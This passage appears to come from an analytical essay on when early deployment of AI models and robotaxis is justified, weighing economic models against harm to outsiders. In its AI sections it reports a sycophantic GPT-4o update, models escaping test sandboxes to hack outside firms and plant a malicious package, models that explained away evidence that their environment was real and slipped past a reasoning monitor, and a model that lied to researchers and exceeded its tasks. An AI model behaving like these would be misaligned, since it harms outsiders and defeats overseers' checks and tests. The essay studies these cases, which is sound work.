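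The savings example also depends on the fault appearing in the weaker model and the correction carrying over to the stronger one. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems" and accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release in the usual way. It might limit those models to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI has developed, not the AI itself.

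### Users and outsiders as test subjects

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that this reasoning inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. The company released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, which looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than an alternative to it.

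Evidence about whether a model is safe is hard to get before release, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Supporters of iterative deployment can take this as a reason to learn from real use, while opponents can reply that a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous should give it to fewer people.

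Consent is another difficulty. Someone who signs up for an experimental tool accepts some risk of failure, but most people who use a chatbot don't know what has changed in the latest version. Outsiders haven't accepted any risk, just as pedestrians near a test car haven't. They include people whose photographs are given to an image generator by strangers and companies whose systems an AI agent breaks into.

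### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the update's sycophancy to training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

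Changing the weights of the training signals can push a model towards flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5.

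Before the launch, OpenAI had mostly favourable evidence.

| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI considered withholding the update because the experts were uneasy about it, but released it because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

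OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored the response over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

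Very few makers of physical goods could match that speed, but a great many people can use a chatbot in five days. Suppose 250 million people did, and one in 100,000 of them made a harmful decision that the earlier version would not have encouraged, such as stopping a medicine. The rollback would not have reversed the decisions of those 2,500 people. OpenAI's account includes no count of such harm, so the real number could be much lower or higher.

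OpenAI concludes that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it spot the rest. The case only partly supports this, because staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the rules had an entire section on the subject. Just as Uber knew about jaywalkers before its car killed one, OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the launch and could have written a test for it.

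Customers were also poor testers in this case because many people enjoy flattery. August and Niculescu's model of software faults assumes that some users who run into a fault will report it, but here users' ratings reinforced the fault during training, and their approval counted in its favour in the trial. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with less statistical uncertainty.

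Delaying this update for two weeks to investigate the testers' doubts would have done OpenAI little harm. The company had released five major updates of this kind in about a year, and customers already had a version that worked. It probably went ahead because it thought the risk of releasing was small too, since it expected the update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to add a trial phase in some cases for users who volunteer, which partly answers the objection about consent.

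### Grok's failures of July 2025 and early 2026

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in ways that harmed outsiders more directly. Grok answers users in public on Musk's social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed a change to code outside the language model. The code was live for 16 hours and led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

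xAI removed the code, so the correction was even faster than OpenAI's. The failure also cost the company very little time. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, but xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. Within a week the US Department of Defense had announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200m.

The second failure lasted longer. Around the start of 2026, X users asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and, in some cases, children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying customers. Five days later X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

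Governments reacted much more strongly this time. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue under the EU's Digital Services Act.

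OpenAI had not intended its model to flatter people, whereas Grok was doing what its users asked. xAI was at fault for allowing this, and it could have foreseen the misuse because apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. The people in the pictures also could not pressure xAI as customers. xAI tightened its rules within days of the first national blocks, which suggests that the threat to its permission to operate mattered, as it did for Cruise. But public anger was growing at the same time, so it is unclear from the dates which had more effect.

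### Accidents before release

A model can harm outsiders before its company releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had escaped a secure environment and broken into Hugging Face. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test (Fortune, 2026). The disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and it found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed three more in September (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

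OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw. In the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, an outside testing company, Irregular, had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic's and Google's models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The fictional company in Google's exercise and one of those in Anthropic's had the same names as real companies.

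In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It revised that explanation after a fuller study and now identifies two kinds of misbehaviour. One is biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

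The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious package into a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it. When Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, a different Claude model stopped after concluding that its target was real. It carried on in most reruns, so Anthropic thinks the stop may have been luck. According to Sabin, Google's model also stopped, but that single stop may be equally weak evidence that it would do so again. Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden their actions, worked together or pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

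The incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular notified the AI companies in late July. OpenAI recognised ChatGPT's sycophancy within three days because so many people were using it. A test that goes wrong at night on a rented computer has no users to notice the problem, so one of the conditions for easy correction is missing.

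Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also added a program that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm before each test that the environment has no internet connection, unless the test needs one. They must also check that the task is solvable, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor it as it works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

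Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, and believes the incidents would not have happened if that layer had worked. Checking a connection takes very little time compared with developing a model. Anthropic therefore gained almost no speed from these accidents, just as Uber gained little by removing its second operator.

Some of the other precautions take more computing power or time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Both measures would set back a developer in a close race, which may explain why neither company had monitored all its tests this closely before the accidents.

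### Whether a behavioural fix works like a patch

An engineer fixing an ordinary program can usually find the faulty lines and check that the program no longer fails there. But a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can identify the few that make it flatter people. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

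OpenAI's fix for GPT-4o worked like a patch because the company restored an earlier version whose behaviour it already knew. A rollback does not help if the earlier version has the same fault. Filters and monitors also resemble patches because engineers can update them without retraining the model. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its 2026 incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

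Retraining is less predictable. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study from Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models, which they measured with a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases much like the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked far better, cutting its misbehaviour on the test to about zero even though giving advice is very different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

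After an accident, a developer in a hurry is likely to choose the less reliable method, which is to train the model on similar cases, repeat the test it failed and release it when the score improves. Kutasov and colleagues' result suggests that the score could improve while the underlying tendency remains. Waymo may have had a similar problem with its school-bus fix.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

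Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI found that when its long-running model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. Anthropic added more varied alignment exercises, which reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time, which would still be an unacceptable failure rate in a software patch. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their rate in a real setting could differ.

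Rare misbehaviour is also slow to rule out. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs in which, according to Anthropic, a model could have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. By the rule of three, a company would need about 70,500 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a new model does this less often. The runs that went wrong lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At 20 hours each, 70,500 runs would take about 1.4 million hours. A company with enough computers can do many runs at once, but the result would apply only to situations like the ones it tested.

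### Releases that companies held back

AI companies sometimes decide to wait. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). During internal tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to treat such faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

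OpenAI lost only a little by waiting. It had planned the release for October and instead released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which had come out in September. When new versions appear this often, skipping one causes a delay of about a month. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if the faulty model were its only answer to a rival. The company also had a selfish reason to be careful, because a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, Reuters reported.

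OpenAI had already slowed down once, in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached what it calls a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at that level could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also left its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it tested smaller ones. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, though it treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards.

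In November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, he also said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Without such a wait, a lab can use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one.

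The release pause has no fixed end date, so it could hurt Anthropic more than a delay of known length. But it probably did little harm at first, because Anthropic had released a leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, only three weeks earlier. The total harm will depend on how long the filters take and what rivals release in the meantime.

### Safety frameworks that allow for rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

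OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival prevents the worst outcome in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams undercut each other until nobody takes any precautions. If OpenAI's safety level were 0.8 and a rival released a model at 0.5, OpenAI could drop to 0.51 but not to 0.49. Even so, the least careful company would determine how far every company with such a clause could lower its safety level.

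The condition about overall risk may be easy to meet. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a severe cyberattack. Attackers who already have that model gain little from a second one, so OpenAI's release might raise the chance to only 11%. OpenAI's leaders could reasonably call that a small increase. If four more companies reason the same way and each add a percentage point, the chance reaches 15%.

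The clause could also discourage a rival from cutting its safeguards. An AI company gains less from skipping precautions if OpenAI will soon do the same, just as a shop gains little from lowering its prices if its competitor has promised to match them. This only works if the rival expects OpenAI to respond quickly, and the public announcement and risk assessment would both slow the response.

The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It was rewriting the document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not seem to have published a new version since.

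Anthropic has also adjusted its safety policy to account for competitors. In a footnote to the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors kept advancing. Nine months later, Anthropic paused its releases without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

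## When early accidents benefit society

The developer's decision rule counts only the developer's own gains and losses. Society bears the whole harm from an accident, h, whoever pays for it, and it benefits from each month saved by everything people gain from having the technology a month sooner. If self-driving cars end up much safer than human drivers, each month of delay also means more road deaths, and nobody charges the company for those deaths or pays it to prevent them.

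### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many Americans would die on the roads if self-driving cars went on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and how many would die if buyers had to wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios, including the following two.

| | Launch when slightly safer | Launch when nearly perfect |
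|---|---|---|
| Launch year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Time until the cars do 80% of all driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-launch scenario, the cars improve through use and are about 90% safer by 2035. Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reports that the 10% rule saved more lives than either stricter rule in every scenario over the long term and in nearly all of them over the short term. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company at the time and said that he had no influence on the work.

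*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that users of the model have to supply their own assumptions, including how fast automated cars spread and improve. The totals therefore depend on those assumptions and are not forecasts.

A much simpler version with invented figures shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving, and the cars' share of driving rises in a straight line to 80% and stays there. Cars launched in 2020 improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer than human drivers over 15 years. The other dates are RAND's.

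| Assumption changed | Lives saved by 2070, launch in 2020 | Lives saved by 2070, launch in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 840,000 | 432,000 |
| Early cars start 50% more dangerous than human drivers | 822,000 | 432,000 |
| Late cars reach 80% of driving in 10 years | 840,000 | 720,000 |
| Early cars never get more than 10% safer | 96,000 | 432,000 |

The cars' safety at launch hardly affects the total, because few of them are on the road in the early years. Their later improvement has a much larger effect. If they stay only 10% safer, waiting for better ones saves more than four times as many lives.

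The case for early launch therefore depends on whether the cars need widespread use to improve. RAND's report said large safety gains might be slow and difficult to achieve before deployment. Waymo's experience suggests that a small deployment can be enough, since its cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives a total of 3.3 trillion miles driven by Americans in 2024, or about 50 million miles every eight minutes. Waymo's record doesn't yet cover deaths, but it supports early use of a small fleet much more than early sale of unfinished cars to millions of people.

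A public backlash could also reverse the result. Kalra warned that a crash by even a relatively safe car could bring the industry to a halt. Suppose an early launch either saves RAND's 1.1 million lives or provokes a ban until 2070 and saves none, while a late launch carries no risk of a ban. The early launch saves more lives on average as long as the chance of a ban is below 47%. Crashes involving Uber and Cruise cars halted those companies' driving but not the whole industry's, so the real chance is probably well below 47%. RAND still concluded that launching when cars are somewhere between barely better than human drivers and nearly perfect might save the most lives.

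These comparisons concern the date when the whole industry launches. A company that launches six months sooner by taking risks may only win customers from a rival that would have served them just as safely. In that case the company gains, but road deaths hardly change.

### Lessons that benefit other companies

A company's experience can also help others. If one robotaxi developer discovers that its cars misread a type of road-works sign, its rivals can check their own cars for the same fault, and later passengers ride in safer cars. This benefit to others is a positive externality, and a company that ignores it may put fewer unfinished cars on the road than would be best for society.

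Whether a company drives too little or too much depends on how this benefit compares with the harm it doesn't pay for. In the earlier example, a learning mile costs $2 in care and causes $1 of expected harm. If the company pays 30% of the harm, the mile costs the company $2.30 and society $3. The company will drive too little if what other people learn from each mile is worth more than the 70-cent difference, and too much if it is worth less.

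*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models the benefits of early deployment. Two firms deploy machines in one period, and the data make their machines more productive in the next. If the firms pool their data, each machine helps improve both fleets, but its owner considers only the gain to its own fleet. Both firms therefore deploy fewer machines in the first period than would maximise their joint profit. The basic model doesn't include accidents, so it can't show that firms deploy too few machines when accidents could harm outsiders.

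Pooling data can even reduce early deployment. If the first 100 cars provide nearly all the useful information, a company that can use its rival's data has little reason to collect its own. But if the second 100 cars are almost as informative as the first, sharing data makes every car more productive and encourages both companies to deploy more.

Economists have found the same temptation to free-ride in other kinds of experiment. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, describe information as a public good when people can learn from one another's trials. They also found an opposite effect, in which a player experiments more now to encourage others to experiment sooner.

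Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of health authorities testing a new drug and seeing one another's results. Suppose the drug is twice as good as the old one if it works and useless if it doesn't. From their formula, N authorities that cooperate should stop testing when the chance that it works falls to

k / (2k + N)

where k is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a working drug produces successes. If k is 0.5, a single authority stops at 25%, while four that cooperate continue until 10%. But if the four act separately and all follow the same strategy, they also stop at 25%, because each ignores the value of its results to the others. They may abandon a good drug too soon.

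Self-driving companies are much more secretive than these health authorities. Most don't publish their mileage, and the data Waymo publishes reveal little about how to correct the software. Tong and Manea give one reason for secrecy. Shared data let every firm produce more, which lowers prices, so a firm may earn less by sharing even though its own machines improve. Customers gain from the lower prices, so sharing can still benefit society when a firm refuses to do it.

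Harm to outsiders probably outweighs these benefits where lessons stay secret and victims struggle to claim damages. The benefits could well outweigh the harm when a careful developer publishes what it learns and pays for the damage its crashes cause. A company can also wait too long for reasons unrelated to learning, as when a software monopolist delays its release because it sells too few copies.

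### Whether to adopt a risky technology slowly or quickly

Two economic models of AI reach opposite conclusions about early use, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that speeds up growth in every sector of the economy but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one, so the damage continues. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Gradual adoption lets society enjoy some of the benefits while it learns how likely a disaster is.

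In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology then couldn't switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years before adopting the new one, and full adoption takes about 40 years.

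If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, partly because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of them. Private firms adopt too early in this model because they count only part of the damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning through use. In Gans's model of learning through use, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals adoption as a share of full adoption, so society learns nothing if it doesn't use the technology.

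Suppose a technology brings $10m of benefits a year at full use, with a 30% chance that it also does $30m of damage a year. It lasts two years, future money is worth as much as present money, and a year of laboratory work would certainly reveal any harm. The table shows the best plan in each case and the expected net benefit over both years.

| How society learns about the harm | It can withdraw the technology | It cannot withdraw the technology |
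|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Full use at once, $8m | 58% use in the first year, $3m |
| In a laboratory | Full use at once, $8m | Wait a year, $7m |

If society can withdraw the technology, it should start using it immediately in both cases, because the expected benefit in the first year is positive. If it can't, the best plan depends on how society learns whether the technology is harmful. Waiting is worthwhile if laboratory work can reveal the harm, but if harm shows up only in use, society has to take some risk to learn anything.

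Learning through use can justify trying a technology that looks slightly harmful on balance. If the possible damage is $35m, society should expect to lose $0.5m in the first year. Full use is still worth $6.5m over the two years if society can stop after discovering harm, whereas the best it can do without learning is zero. If a laboratory could find the harm, waiting would be worth $7m.

The two models differ first on whether people can discover harm without using the technology. How much harm a mistake does then depends on whether they can reverse its use. Gans thinks laboratory testing works best for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as many physical products, and worst when people change their behaviour in response. Self-driving cars have both kinds of problem, because their safety depends on their brakes and on how other drivers react.

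In these models, a technology is "reversible" if people can stop using it, even if they can't undo the injuries it has caused. A company can take its robotaxis off the road in a day, so they fit Gans's reversible case even if they have killed someone. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose files it has published for anyone to copy.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people about harms, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans's irreversible case also favours partial use when harms can be discovered only through use, so the two papers disagree less in practice than their opposing conclusions suggest. Neither model includes differences in who gets hurt.

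### People who never agreed to the test

In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, Brad Templeton makes close to the most extreme version of the argument from total benefit. A car 80 times as dangerous as a human driver, with one death per million miles, would kill about 100 people in 100 million miles of testing. Once much safer cars drive a trillion miles a year, they would kill 2,000 people a year, where human drivers would have killed 12,500. On those figures, the 100 deaths would be worthwhile if they brought that future forward by three and a half days.

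The calculation holds only if testing leads to a safe car and the extra danger makes that happen sooner. Templeton accepts that if the cars never become safer than human drivers, the 100 people die for nothing. He also opposes risks that a company could avoid by spending money without losing time. Early aviation shows how large such risks can be. In testimony to Congress, Kalra compared the US government's Air Mail Service, which had one death per 789,000 miles, with commercial flying in the same era, which had one per 13,500 miles. The Federal Aviation Administration credits the difference to a strict safety programme. Flying was new for both, so most of the commercial deaths were probably not necessary for learning.

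Even a necessary risk may fall on the wrong people. Front airbags had saved an estimated 50,457 American lives by 2017 and killed about 320 people by 2009, according to figures that Scanlon and colleagues cite. Early airbags inflated with enough force to protect an adult man without a seat belt, which made them dangerous to children, small women and the elderly. Many people objected that airbags protected healthy adults at the expense of the vulnerable, and saving more than 150 lives for each death doesn't resolve that objection.

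In self-driving tests, too, many of the people who will benefit are not the ones at risk. In the simple version of RAND's model, cars that start 50% more dangerous than human drivers cause about 1,900 extra deaths in a little over five years, then save far more lives. A 20-year-old who cares only about survival would probably accept that exchange, but an 80-year-old in a test city faces the early danger and may not live long enough to benefit from safer roads. Compensation would help victims who survive, but it can't give anyone a choice about taking part.

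Defenders of testing reply that ordinary driving also endangers people who never agreed to it. Templeton suggests judging a test by how much risk it adds, as we do with drivers, rather than by the death that eventually results. This is a good reply if a prototype and its attentive safety driver are together as safe as an ordinary car, because a pedestrian then has no stronger complaint about the prototype than about any other car.

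The reply is much weaker for a car that is more dangerous than the traffic around it. Most adults both impose the risk of ordinary driving and benefit from it, as with learner drivers, and they can vote to change the traffic laws. This doesn't fully justify ordinary driving, because some people never drive. But one risk imposed without consent is a poor reason to add a larger one, especially when a company sets the level of risk and keeps much of the gain. A public decision to allow a test, with limits on the danger, would meet part of the objection, though residents who voted against it would still be exposed.

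### When the social case holds

The social case for early use is strongest when the system is already about as safe as what it replaces. Few people then face a higher risk than before, which removes most of the conflict between total benefit and consent. But this argument applies only if the system replaces something. A test car driving around a city without passengers adds traffic, so it adds some danger even if it drives as well as a person. A developer also cannot show early on that its cars have a death rate similar to that of human drivers.

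Early accidents benefit society only if the developer also uses what it learns, and preferably shares it. Uber learned little about jaywalkers from Elaine Herzberg's death because it already knew about that hazard. When a crash reveals something new, publishing the cause could help other companies avoid similar crashes. Tong and Manea oppose blanket data-sharing rules because the value of sharing varies widely between industries. Requiring companies to report only the causes of dangerous failures would reveal much less commercially useful data than requiring them to share everything their fleets record.

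Finally, the possible harm has to be limited. A fleet of 100 cars can hurt a limited number of people before its owner stops it, but a fault or cyberattack that affects a million cars at once could kill thousands in a day. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system can go straight to release or needs a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw it. The limit on exposure may have to be tight. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a regulator that can't control a firm's defences has to rely more on restricting how widely the firm deploys AI.

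A small trial limits the harm only if the system can't escape the trial or do great damage within it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of very large damage justifies a longer wait, even when the expected damage is small. This applies most strongly to an AI model that could help someone carry out a devastating attack, because an attacker might need only one copy.

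## When learning without violations is commercially viable

A developer may wait until its system is safe even if it cares nothing for other people, as long as waiting is more profitable. By the decision rule, this happens when the time saved is worth less than the accidents would cost the developer:

b × m < a × (s × h + r)

By launching early, the hypothetical robotaxi company saves six months worth $20m each but expects four extra accidents, each causing $15m of harm and $5m of other losses. The table varies one of these quantities at a time and shows the value at which an early launch would break even.

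| Quantity | Original value | Break-even if the company pays 30% of the harm | Break-even if it pays all of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months saved (m) | 6 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Value of a month (b) | $20m | $6.3m | $13.3m |
| Extra accidents (a) | 4 | 12.6 | 6 |
| Other losses per accident (r) | $5m | $25.5m | $15m |

If the company pays 30% of the harm, a single quantity has to change enormously before the company waits. Several smaller changes together can also be enough. For example, if the company pays for all the harm, saves five months instead of six, and loses $10m per accident in other ways, both sides of the rule equal $100m.

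The business must also still be profitable after the delay. Suppose the robotaxi service is worth $150m if it launches now, before the cost of any accidents, and a six-month delay would cost $120m, leaving $30m. With the 10% risk of a suspension after each accident, the expected cost of accidents is $156m, so launching now would lose money and the company waits. If the service were worth only $100m, both plans would lose money and the company would give up. Making accidents more expensive can therefore end a project as well as slow it down, a drawback that making safety quicker to achieve doesn't have.

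### What each measure changes

Better substitutes for real-world exposure reduce m. If simulation and closed tracks let a cautious company launch within 1.9 months of a reckless one, the company would wait even if it paid for only 30% of the harm. But these tools also make the early version safer, which lowers a and makes an early launch cheaper. With two expected accidents instead of four, the break-even falls to just under one month. The company might still launch early, though it would hurt fewer people. To rule out violations, it would also need a starting policy it knows is safe.

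Under full liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes (s = 1), provided it has insurance or enough money set aside. The company in the example would still launch early. To stop it through damages alone, courts would have to make it pay $25m for every $15m of harm.

The effect of liability also depends on how many accidents the company expects. Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging developers for harm generally fails to produce the best decisions when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. An optimistic company underestimates what it will owe and launches too early. The regulator would need to know how optimistic the company is to offset this with a higher charge.

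The threat of suspension raises r, and it keeps its force when competition makes time more valuable. Let P be the chance of a suspension and L its length in months. Leaving damages aside, the company waits when

P × L × b > m × b, or simply P × L > m

A 34% chance of losing 20 months is an expected loss of about seven months, which exceeds the six months saved whether a month is worth $2m or $200m. This holds when the regulator suspends only one company. If it suspends the whole industry, no company falls behind its rivals, so each loses much less and has less reason to be careful.

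Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for danger. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. Suppose spending 20% of its resources on investigation gives the firm a 20% chance of learning how harmful the product is, but cuts its chance of a working product from 100% to 80%. If the regulator leaves products of unknown harm on sale and fines only known harm, the firm does best not to investigate. If the regulator bans products of unknown harm but sets fines that take all the profit once the harm is known, the firm still gains nothing by investigating.

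Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a regulator may have to accept some bad decisions after launch to encourage research before it. For example, the regulator could cap the fines for very harmful products, so that a firm that reveals the harm keeps some profit. They also find that each firm investigates less when it has rivals, though several firms together may investigate more than a monopolist would.

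When customers can see how safe a product is, they raise r by leaving after an accident. In the base example, their departures would have to cost the company another $20.5m per accident. At an annual profit of $200 per customer, that means losing about 100,000 customers for a year after each accident. Buyers do push for safety in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, but they bear part of the loss themselves, unlike most robotaxi passengers.

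A rule that binds all rivals lowers b, because no company can gain a lead by hurrying. If a rule cut the value of a month to $2.5m, as removing the contest does in Gan's example, the robotaxi company would launch early only if doing so saved more than 15 months. The rule has to cover every serious rival, including those abroad.

### Approval before sale

Under pre-market approval, a company can't sell its product until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. The company can no longer earn income by selling early, but it still benefits from testing quickly, because the company that gathers its evidence first can sell first. Without limits on testing, requiring approval may just move the accidents from customers to people near the tests.

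Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare approval with two alternatives, liability and orders to withdraw a product. Their model works as follows:

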